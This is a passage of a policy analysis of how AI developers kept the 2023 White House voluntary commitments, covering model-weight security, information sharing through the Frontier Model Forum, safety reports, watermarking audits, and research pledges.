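The leading developers have since said more about the security they are aiming for. METR's list of safety policies includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, all of which call for stronger security as models become more capable.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly, recommending security from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest level reserved for models that could do AI research with little human help. It has said that it has SL2 in place. That disclosure is useful and doesn't tell thieves how to steal the weights, but it doesn't settle whether Google has kept pledge 3, because SL2 does not include protection against insiders.

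OpenAI's 2025 framework has a "High" security standard and leaves a stricter "Critical" standard for later. The High standard is hard to place on RAND's scale because OpenAI does not specify which attackers it should stop. The company promised to publish summaries of its security findings and audits, which would give outsiders more information than they had in 2024.

Anthropic, the only company that earned the insider point in the scoring study, says it has put in place a standard meant to protect its weights from most attackers. In the 2025 version of its policy, it excluded state-backed operations aimed specifically at the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic was open about these exclusions, but those insiders are among the people an insider-threat programme most needs to watch.

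Outside estimates are rough. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at around SL3, enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not a determined state. In a later report about protecting research ideas, RAND wrote only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. If the SL3 estimate is right, these companies have probably kept pledge 3. But the estimate is higher than the level Google DeepMind has claimed for itself, and the companies have not published enough for anyone to check it.

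SL3 may have been a reasonable goal for the models of 2023. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, was more concerned about future models than existing ones and thought it plausible that models would matter to national security within two years.

Some companies have also made themselves more attractive targets for foreign spies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A company that works with one country's armed forces has to expect attention from other countries' intelligence services, and SL3 is not designed to stop them.

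#### Reported breaches

As far as public reports show, the best-known breaches at these companies did not involve stolen weights. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. Such information can help a competitor or a later attacker.

The more serious case came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. An unauthorised group reportedly reached the model on launch day using access Anthropic had given a contractor. The group could use the model, but there was no report that it had copied the weights. Since pledge 3 was about controlling who could copy a model, the incident doesn't show that Anthropic broke it.

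## Sharing risk information and reporting to the public

When a company suffers a security breach or discovers that its model can help with something dangerous, it has to decide whom to tell. Pledge 6 covers what it tells the public, and Pledge 2 what it shares with other companies and governments. That private sharing can include details that would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak that still works.

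### The consortium and the Forum

All sixteen signatories kept their promise in pledge 2 to join a forum by joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The National Institute of Standards and Technology launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, so that companies, universities and civil society groups could develop guidelines together for testing AI and managing its risks. Wang and colleagues were right to give every signatory the point, because the pledge asks for a forum that develops shared standards. However, the government had created this forum, so the companies only had to sign up.

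The consortium is so large that it is a poor place to reveal an unfixed weakness. For the separate point on sharing information about risks, the researchers required a forum that limits who can join and what members do with the information, so the consortium did not qualify.

The Frontier Model Forum is a closed group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It still had only those six members in June 2026, according to its executive director's statement to a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

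All six companies have signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the Forum made public in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data;
- threats, such as who is trying to break into a model and by what route;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

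A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including designing better tests and generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap. Exchanging technical information with competitors can create antitrust problems, and the members also want to protect their trade secrets. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers.

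By February 2026, the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology and hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum later reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member firms but gave no examples or totals, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies exchange warnings.

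Even so, the channel could help when a non-disclosure agreement stops an outside researcher from telling more than one developer about a jailbreak. A Forum member that receives such a report can now use the channel to warn the other five.

### Points for sharing that had barely begun

The Forum announced its agreement about three months after the scoring study's cut-off. Wang and colleagues still gave each of the six members two points for belonging to the Forum: one for sharing information with other companies and one for taking part in a forum that passes on risks. In their published reasons, they say only that the Forum shares information or makes sharing easier.

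The Forum had done a little information sharing before the agreement. It had tried out briefings based on members' publications and helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. Advance notice of a paper would be useful, but a briefing on a published paper would not meet the researchers' condition that companies share something beyond what is already public.

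Some other points for pledge 2 are just as doubtful. IBM earned the point for sharing information with other companies because it belongs to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, though the researchers cited no evidence that members exchange private information. They refused Inflection the same point because its membership of a different group, the Partnership on AI, did not appear to involve such exchanges. Stability AI got the point for a forum that shares information about risks, but it had only promised to share information about child sexual abuse material.

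These decisions greatly affect the study's average for pledge 2. The published average of 53% counts nine companies as sharing information with other companies, but the published reasons support only seven. Counting seven lowers the average to 50%, and also removing the twelve points for Forum membership lowers it to 31%.

That lower figure is a better estimate of how much sharing anyone could demonstrate in 2024, but it doesn't mean the Forum's members broke the pledge. They had promised to "work toward" sharing, and they did so by negotiating the legal terms for a year before they began to share.

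The ten signatories outside the Forum earned much less credit, and eight of them earned only the point for joining the consortium. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of frontier models, which would not help a company such as Adobe or Salesforce.

The Forum's agreement is also narrower than pledge 2, which mentions "trust and safety risks" in general. The agreement doesn't cover ordinary fraud and harassment. The Forum argues that a broad scheme would send its members too many reports of little value, while a narrow one brings together the teams already working on the same problem. This is a sensible way to run a technical forum, but it leaves open where the companies should share what they learn about more common kinds of misuse.

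### What the companies told the government

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for sharing information with the government. They earned them for agreements signed in August 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. According to Brookings (2024), the institute's agreements are for red-team testing, especially of general-purpose models that could affect national security.

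This kind of access is better than a briefing because government testers can see what the model does instead of relying on what the company chooses to mention. The American and British institutes also published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before the end of 2024, so the arrangement left some public evidence.

The other fourteen companies had plenty of contact with governments, but none of it met the researchers' requirement of a lasting arrangement to share non-public information.

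- Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Scale AI supplied services to federal agencies. They had not disclosed what they told those customers about risks.
- Cohere and Stability AI had taken part in a Senate forum on AI. The Senate had invited them, and the contact did not continue.
- Nvidia had contributed to a national AI research programme and was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on identifying AI-generated images.
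- Google mentioned conferences and other meetings but did not make clear whether officials learned anything there that was not already public.

The zeros probably mean that formal channels were rare in 2024, since few companies would keep quiet about an arrangement that makes them look responsible. Any of these companies may still have warned officials privately.

Voluntary channels between AI developers and the US government have since become more common. Meserole told the subcommittee that many frontier developers had them, including through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The testimony cites a *Guardian* report from May 2026 on a deal by companies including Google and Microsoft to let the government review models for national security risks before release.

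The Forum itself has made less progress with governments. In July 2023, the month of the first White House announcement, its founders gave it the task of sharing information among companies, governments and others. In May 2026 it was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners".

The Frontier Model Forum has an explanation for the delay. It distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority after a serious event. Companies will share less if warning one another could trigger a legal duty to report, or lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows, and on when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public. These are real obstacles, and Congress or the agencies could remove some of them. But the companies knew in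 2023 that they were promising to share with governments as well as with one another.

Meserole's testimony also gives a reason to doubt how well the pledge had worked. Meserole argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models, including Claude Mythos Preview, followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years, yet policymakers' awareness of it had been "relatively low". The companies aren't solely to blame, because much of the evidence was public. But the White House had wanted them to tell governments about dangerous capabilities, and well-informed officials would have had less reason to be surprised.

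### Meta's claim that publishing is sharing

Meta counted its public model documents as information sharing in an account of its safety policies for the British government's AI summit in 2023.

Sharing risk information publicly has some merit, because a public document reaches every government and competitor at once, including the companies that can't join the Forum. It also suits a company that publishes its model weights and so expects strangers to run its models. The White House never specified that the sharing had to be private. Wang and colleagues added that condition, which also counted against Salesforce, even though the researchers agreed that the more than twenty articles it had published were useful to governments and other companies.

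The researchers still have the better argument. If publishing were enough to meet pledge 2's promise to share information, any company that kept pledge 6 would also keep pledge 2, and the White House would have had little reason to ask for both. Pledge 6 also lets companies leave out dangerous findings, which competitors and officials most need to hear about and which a company that only publishes can't share with them.

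The disagreement had little effect on Meta's score. Meta received the point for sharing with other companies because it belonged to the Forum, and missed only the point for sharing with the government.

### What the model reports contained

Some indicators for pledge 6 were easier to meet than others. All sixteen companies reported capabilities, for which the researchers accepted almost any description. Adobe's was a press release about its image generator, and Inflection's was a set of sample questions and answers. Companies often reported inappropriate uses in a licence, usage policy or terms of service that applied to many products.

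The researchers applied the indicator for limitations unevenly. Cohere got the point for listing the languages its model supports, and Google got it for a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI didn't get it for the o1 system card, although the card discusses safety problems. A user would probably learn more about what can go wrong from OpenAI's document than from Cohere's list.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for evaluations of severe safety risks. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published other kinds of safety tests but got no credit.

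The White House's wording is more lenient toward those five. Companies pledged to report "the safety evaluations conducted", so a company that never tested for weapons risks but published every test it ran could claim to have kept this part of pledge 6. On that reading, up to ten of the sixteen companies complied. Skipping the weapons tests would instead be a problem under pledge 1.

Meta did not get the point for effects on society because its model card for Llama 3.3 covered weapons, hacking and child safety but not fairness or bias. The researchers gave OpenAI the point, citing weapons risks and effects on different occupations, but neither is a good substitute for the "fairness and bias" named in the pledge.

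Only Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI published the results of adversarial testing. Cohere reported how its model performed on a standard test for biased language, but the researchers did not count that as adversarial testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore the only companies for which the public could find out both whether a model was dangerous and how well it resisted misuse.

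These scores also don't measure whether companies published reports on time or for every model, because the researchers judged only one flagship model per company. A company could score well and then release its next model without a report. For Google, the researchers judged Gemini 1.0, released in December 2023, although Google had released newer versions by the cut-off. The sources they list for Google's reports on appropriate and inappropriate uses are about Gemma, a separate family of models whose weights Google publishes.

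### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Critics accused two of the highest-scoring companies of doing this in spring 2025.

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most intelligent model, without a model card. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Several AI policy specialists complained that the card had too little detail to judge the model's risks, and Google later published more.

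The scope clause covered Gemini 2.5 Pro on any reasonable reading, since the model was far stronger than GPT-4 and among the strongest in the world when it came out. Calling it experimental doesn't help Google much, because the White House made no exception for experimental models and members of the public were already using this one. But pledge 6 has no deadline, so its wording supports the defence that Google promised a report and delivered one. The delay still defeated the purpose of the pledge for the first three weeks, when people were using the model without the information the White House thought they should have.

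The case against OpenAI is stronger in one respect, because OpenAI never intended to publish a separate report on GPT-4.1. It released the model to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and said that GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI later included GPT-4.1 on a public web page of safety test results, which covers part of what OpenAI pledged to publish.

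Whether OpenAI owed a full report on GPT-4.1 depends on what "current" means in the scope clause. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4, and OpenAI advertised it as better than GPT-4o. If "current" refers to July 2023, the clause covered GPT-4.1 and OpenAI broke its promise. If it refers to the date of each release, OpenAI didn't owe one, because it already had stronger models, such as o1.

The first reading is more likely, but by 2025 it would have required a full safety report for nearly everything companies released, because many small, cheap models were by then better than GPT-4. OpenAI could reasonably doubt that anyone had intended this. Its position would have been stronger if it had explained how it understood the clause in 2023, before it had a model to exempt.

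### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers disclosure more generally. Each year it scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Wang and colleagues based their method on the index, and two of the four researchers, Bommasani and Klyman, also work on it.

In the December 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers replaced many questions with more demanding ones and assessed a somewhat different group of companies, so part of the fall comes from the new test. Six of the thirteen had signed the 2023 commitments.

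| Company | Pledge 6 score in the scoring study | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 86% | 95 |
| Anthropic | 100% | 46 |
| Google | 86% | 41 |
| Amazon | 86% | 39 |
| OpenAI | 71% | 35 |
| Meta | 71% | 31 |

Apart from IBM, the companies did far worse on the index than on pledge 6. The index covers training data, computing power and the effects of models after release, where companies disclose least. The White House didn't ask for information about the first two, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke the pledge. IBM sells AI to other businesses, which often want to know how a supplier built its models. Its result shows that a large company can disclose most of what the index covers, so the others could evidently publish much more than they promised in 2023.

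### Reporting duties that are now law

The companies intended their promises to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". Since 2025, several governments have passed or begun to apply such rules.

| Law | In effect from | Main reporting duties | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Technical documentation, a summary of training data, serious incidents | Mostly regulators; the public gets the training-data summary |
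| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, serious incidents | The public; a state emergency office for incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A safety framework, serious incidents | The public; the state for incidents |

California's law is the closest to pledge 6. It applies to developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report must describe the model's intended uses, summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks, and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

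This would have settled most of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a report published three weeks after release would be late. Google might still have relied on an exception for releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but that would be hard to argue for a product that paying subscribers were using. The law also replaces the vague idea of a model's overall power with an amount of computing. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI would have had to check a number instead of interpreting the word "current". Outsiders would find this harder to check, because companies often keep that number secret.

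European rules are broader but require less disclosure to the public. Developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and document the results. They give most of that documentation to the European Commission's AI Office, which can demand more and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The office can therefore check claims that readers of a model card have to take on trust. The public gets a summary of the training data, a subject the 2023 commitments did not cover.

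Parts of pledge 2 have become compulsory too. Under California's law, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will require reports within 72 hours. These duties apply only after something goes wrong, so they don't replace the early warnings companies promised to share. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction and thinks near misses are better suited to voluntary channels.

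The largest signatories could now argue that California's law has ended their promise to publish reports on severe risks, but that argument would be much weaker for the rest of pledge 6. The law covers catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone kill dozens of people, and doesn't require companies to report on bias or discrimination. The 2023 promise to report publicly on those harms still applies, and nine of the sixteen signatories had not shown that they were keeping it.

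## Labelling AI-generated images, video and audio

In pledge 5, the companies promised to add robust provenance data or watermarks to the images, video and audio that their models produce. They also promised detection tools and work on a shared technical framework.

Assessments of this pledge differ widely. Wang and colleagues gave the companies an average of 92% on it, despite giving low marks for most of the other pledges, and Heikkilä graded the companies "good". People who have tested the products are much less impressed. In March 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, checked whether social media platforms label AI content. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on the subject, said the results confirmed that "voluntary commitments by the tech companies in the study cannot be taken seriously".

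### How labels work and how they get lost

A watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the picture itself, so it remains when someone copies the file without its attached data. But the European Broadcasting Union (EBU 2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, reports that heavy compression, filters or edits can prevent SynthID's detector from finding it. The detector also missed a Google-made image when someone photographed it on a screen. Some internet users have built tools that they claim remove the watermark.

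Companies can also label a file by attaching data to it. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded. A tool that follows the standard stores a text record of which system made the picture in the image file, alongside the pixels, and adds a cryptographic signature. Anyone can check the signature, so a forger can't change the record without being detected. Users see these records as Content Credentials.

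But a signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. Social media platforms often strip attached data automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*). A company can partly make up for this loss, as Adobe does, by storing a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the picture itself, and using it to match a stripped copy to the original record.

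### What the companies did not have to label

Pledge 5 leaves out text and weaker models, and companies have to mark content only from systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed".

This was a reasonable concession in July 2023, when few companies had a watermark ready. But the companies had no deadline for developing one, so a company could keep this part of the pledge while releasing unmarked image generators, as long as it was still working on its watermark. OpenAI was still comparing labelling techniques when it released DALL-E 3 that autumn, so it probably had no duty to mark the model's images, though it later did.

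Apple, the only signatory to score no points on pledge 5, could use the same defence. If its planned image labels were not ready by the end of 2024, the pledge did not yet require it to mark anything.

The timing condition doesn't excuse Apple from working on shared standards. Of the eight signatories that make image or audio models, six sat on C2PA's steering committee, and the other two, Apple and Stability AI, had no affiliation with the group. Apple may have contributed to standards elsewhere, but Wang and colleagues found no sign of it.

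### What the 92% contains

Eight of the sixteen signatories got full marks automatically, including Inflection, which had no formal watermarking system. It was fair not to penalise these companies, but their scores are not evidence that they labelled their content, and including those scores raises the study's overall average.

Amazon received one automatic point too, because its Nova models don't generate sound. Excluding automatic points, the eight companies that make image or audio models earned 26 of the 31 available points, or 84%. Apple missed four and Stability AI missed one. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI missed none.

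Meta's full marks are the least convincing. Meta earned the point for marking audio with AudioSeal, a watermarking technique for AI-generated speech, but the researchers cited no evidence that the company used it in a product. They also gave Meta the point for a detection tool because it had mentioned building tools to identify markers. That seems inconsistent, since Apple got nothing for saying what it intended to do. Without these two points, the average would fall to 77%, still higher than for any other pledge.

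The large companies also had their own reasons to label content. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that training on AI-generated material makes models worse, so a company benefits from being able to recognise its own output. Several of these companies also run search engines or social networks and don't want them filled with unmarked fakes. These incentives may therefore explain a good result on pledge 5 better than the promise does.

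### Testing the image generators

Rijsbosch and two colleagues at Maastricht University made images with 50 widely used AI systems and examined the files, rather than relying on what companies had published.

The researchers asked each system for at least two pictures, a harmless one of a PhD student and an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They saved the pictures as an ordinary user would, then checked them for metadata, C2PA records and two known types of invisible watermark. They also read each provider's documentation and, where they could, its code.

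Only 19 of the 50 systems used a mark that software could read, and five of those marked only some of their images. Nine systems added a visible label, but users could avoid it in five of them, for example by paying for a subscription.

Most of the systems counted in these poor figures came from companies that never signed the 2023 commitments. The five products run by signatories did much better.

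| Product | Signatory | Machine-readable mark | Visible label on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | C2PA data | No |
| Firefly | Adobe | C2PA data | Yes |
| Gemini | Google | Watermark and metadata | No |
| Bing Image Creator | Microsoft | C2PA data | No |
| DreamStudio | Stability AI | Watermark | No |

All five companies marked their images, which supports the high scores in the scoring study. Four didn't use visible labels, but that didn't break the promise, because the White House accepted marks that only software can read. However, the White House had also asked for "robust" mechanisms, and three of the five products relied on C2PA data, which a screenshot removes.

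The marks were also much less common in products that companies built on other developers' models. Eight of the ten systems whose providers had developed their own models marked their images, compared with only eleven of the other forty. Many of those forty used models from Stability AI, OpenAI or another developer that marked images in its own products. It is hard to know whom to blame, because an app can lose a mark when it processes or saves an image, and Rijsbosch and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unusual watermarks or lost some metadata while downloading.

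The researchers found no marks on images from two of Stability AI's open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, which they ran on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Pledge 5 didn't cover these models because they came out before Stability AI signed, but both were still among the most downloaded image models on the site in 2025.

Images from open models are difficult to label because most developers add the watermark after the model has made the image. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can skip that step. Developers can make this harder by building the watermark into the way the model generates images, and Meta has worked with other researchers on such methods.

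### What happens on social media

A hidden mark helps people on social media only if the platform reads it and shows a label. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

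The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* describes a smaller test that year with a similar result. Of the eight apps, only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and its notice was easy to miss. One video isn't enough to rank the platforms.

Neither test proves that a signatory broke pledge 5. The companies promised to mark what their own systems made, but they never promised the White House that their social networks would display the marks. TikTok and Pinterest had made no promises to the White House. The failures still defeat much of the pledge's purpose, because a mark can't warn people scrolling through a feed if the platform doesn't display it. They also count against Meta and Google because both had separately told the public that they wanted to help people recognise AI-generated content.

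Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and is a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In those cases, the company that made the content has attached the data, but the platform chooses not to tell its users.

#### Separating the makers from the platforms

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn, and Google was adding C2PA data more consistently.

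The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, published details of the results that make it easier to see where the system failed (IPTC, 2026).

| Maker | How it marked the content | Which platforms labelled it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA data | LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of it |
| Google | A more complex form of C2PA data | LinkedIn labelled all of it, Pinterest none |
| Meta | A field in ordinary photo metadata | Pinterest labelled it and Instagram labelled some; LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not |

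OpenAI did well on labelling. Its marks worked on three platforms, each owned by a different company, so the failures elsewhere were mostly the platforms' fault.

Meta failed both as a maker of AI images and as a platform that hosts them. It sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not appear to attach C2PA data to its images. Its social network Instagram seemed to read only the simpler field that Meta uses, so it missed the marks from Google and OpenAI. If Meta's own images made up about a third of the 105, as the results on LinkedIn and Pinterest suggest, Instagram labelled fewer than half of even those.

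LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had the opposite problem because it read only C2PA data. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both formats. It has an interest in this because the simpler format is its own, but adding a second label would take companies of this size little work.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI literally kept the promise to work on a shared framework by joining C2PA and developing its standard. But these mismatches meant that, nearly three years after the first companies signed, the four still had no format that all their products could write and read.

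### Detection tools

The White House did not say who should be able to use the detection tools the companies promised, so a company could keep the promise with software that only its own staff could run.

Most people had to wait until 2025 or 2026 for a way to check content for AI labels. According to EBU, Google first used its SynthID detector internally, opened it to journalists and early testers in 2025, and then added it to Gemini, Chrome and Google Search. OpenAI released a public detector in 2026, and Meta followed that summer. Meta had said since 2023 that it put an invisible watermark in its images, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not verify this because Meta had not shared a way to detect it. Adobe's public site for reading Content Credentials came earlier.

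The new tools have gaps. OpenAI's detector works on still images and audio but not on video, although OpenAI makes a video generator. In July 2026 Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. But cropping is one of the most common edits people make before sharing a picture, so a watermark that can't survive it only weakly fulfils the promise of robust marking.

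OpenAI now puts Google's SynthID watermark in content from its own tools, alongside C2PA data. With two close competitors using the same watermark, the companies are nearer to the shared framework in pledge 5 than they were in 2024. But people still have to know which detector to try, because each company's tool recognises only that company's content.

### Labelling becomes law

Some AI companies are now legally required to label AI-generated content, under duties in the California AI Transparency Act and the EU's AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2026. California's law applies to AI providers that have at least a million users, counting those outside the state, and whose product is available in California. It requires them to offer a public detection tool.

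The European rules require providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake they made with AI must also disclose that it is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The rules began to apply in August, but providers had until 2 December to make their content detectable.

In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested thirteen providers, including the signatories Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified every image from its own company's tool.

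Most of the seven had never signed the 2023 commitments, since OpenAI and Meta both had public detectors by then. The signatories were therefore ahead of much of the industry, but most existing tools still missed some of the content they were built to recognise.

The AI Act goes further than pledge 5. It covers text, open-source systems, and systems released before their developer had a watermark ready. Pledge 5 required nothing of Anthropic because its models don't produce images or audio, but the company has committed to making its content detectable.

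The European duties apply to the companies that provide AI systems and to the people or organisations that use them to publish content. They don't directly require social networks to label what their users post, and the 2025 and 2026 audits found the largest gap there. IPTC expects laws in California and elsewhere to force platforms to display the information properly.

Such a rule will also have to specify where the label goes. In July 2026 Google announced that it would disclose when an advertiser had used AI to create or change an ad, but Indicator noted that users would have to open a three-dot menu to see the disclosure.

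## Research on societal risks and AI for social benefit

In pledges 7 and 8, the companies promised to support broad kinds of work, such as safety research, child protection and education, without saying how much they would do. This makes the pledges harder to test than pledge 5, which anyone can check by making an image and looking for a mark in the file. In the anniversary review, Heikkilä graded the companies "very good" on both, though she thought pledge 7 was easy for some of the world's richest AI laboratories to meet. In the scoring study, the companies averaged only 55% on pledge 7 and 35% on pledge 8.

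Part of the gap comes from which companies each review covered. Heikkilä graded the first seven signatories, which average 71% on pledge 7 and 43% on pledge 8 in the study. The nine later signatories average 42% and 30%. The rest of the gap comes from what Wang and colleagues were willing to count.

| Part of the pledge | First seven signatories with the point | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7: Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
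| 7: Advance AI safety research | 6 | Inflection |
| 7: Advance privacy | 5 | Anthropic, Inflection |
| 7: Protect children | 7 | None |
| 8: Support research on society's greatest challenges | 4 | Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection |
| 8: Support education and training | 5 | Anthropic, Inflection |
| 8: Help citizens understand AI | 0 | All seven |

The seven companies missed 20 points in total, 12 of them for trust and safety teams or for helping citizens understand AI. Without these two indicators, the companies would average 86% on pledge 7 and 64% on pledge 8.

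### Trust and safety teams

A company earned the point for empowering a trust and safety team if it named the team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google qualified because its trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews before launches, and Inflection because its safety team could block malicious users. Salesforce also receives the point in the published reasons in the study's first version, for hiring researchers to work on trust, but the text lists only Google and Inflection.

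It is fair to ask for evidence of authority, since a team that can't delay a launch or ban a user has little power. It is less fair to insist on a particular team name, because companies may assign the same work to different teams. Microsoft got no credit for its responsible AI council, Adobe got none for its AI ethics engineers, and Meta got none for the staff who build its safety tools, though any of them may do work that another company assigns to trust and safety.

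Inflection's point is also doubtful, because the evidence for it dates from 2023 and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. A policy written before they left is poor evidence about the safety team that remained at the end of 2024.

### Whether research on bias counts

Adobe has the best grounds to dispute its score. Its researchers had helped write a survey of bias and fairness in language models, but Wang and colleagues did not consider this AI safety research and gave the company no point.

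The White House put "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination" in the title of pledge 7, but the researchers took all four of their indicators from a later sentence that doesn't mention bias. A company could therefore do excellent work on one of the pledge's main subjects and score no points for it. There is still a case for separating research on bias from research on AI safety. Many researchers use "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, and a point for research on any harm would tell readers very little.

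They also applied the distinction inconsistently. Apple earned its point for safety research with a paper about making language models produce less toxic text, which is much closer to Adobe's subject than to self-replication or weapons. A separate indicator for research on bias would have avoided the problem.

The standard for work that did count was low. Anthropic got one point for describing a broad research programme that included ways to supervise AI systems and understand their inner workings. Nvidia also got one point, for releasing an open-source toolkit for building safer chatbots. Stability AI got none, although the researchers accepted that publishing its model weights and describing its training data helps others do safety research.

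### Privacy and children

Work on privacy counted only if it concerned what a model generates from a prompt or how the company stores users' data. Apple earned the point with a system for processing AI requests privately in the cloud, and Salesforce earned it with a filter that reduces the personal details in prompts. The researchers found nothing relevant from Anthropic. This looks like an oversight, because in December 2024, shortly before the cut-off, Anthropic published Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having analysts read their conversations.

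Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children even though encryption hides abuse on its platforms. This was the most contentious point they gave in that category, but it was defensible. The encryption affects private messages, and the White House was asking about AI. Encryption also advances privacy, which the companies promised in the same sentence as protecting children, and the White House did not say what a company should do when the two aims conflict.

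The larger problem is that a company had to do little to earn the point. Anthropic earned it by reporting child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which US law requires online services to do once they know about it. For Salesforce, the researchers cited a 2019 source showing that it belonged to a task force, four years before it signed the commitments. Adobe earned the point by matching files against databases of known abuse images, a technique much older than generative AI.

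In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that had allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages allowing this. The report came after the study's cut-off, but it is much stronger evidence about whether Meta was protecting children from its AI than the company's partnerships with child-safety organisations, which don't show how its chatbots treat the children who use them.

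### When a customer is a good cause

Under pledge 8, Heikkilä gave examples of drug companies using the signatories' products. Pfizer had used Claude to study trends in cancer research, and Gilead had used Amazon's AI services to help plan clinical studies. Wang and colleagues did not count commercial services, so they would have given no credit for these examples. They had denied Amazon the point for the same reason.

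The rule is reasonable, because a company that sells computing to thousands of businesses will have some customers doing valuable work, and it would be odd if selling to them were enough to keep a promise to society. But the researchers gave Palantir the point for a partnership in which Tree Energy Solutions, a green energy company, uses Palantir's software. They gave OpenAI the point for working with Color Health, a healthcare company, to get cancer patients into treatment sooner. Either company may have offered more than an ordinary sale, but the published reasons don't indicate that. On that evidence, it is hard to see why Palantir deserved the point and Amazon didn't.

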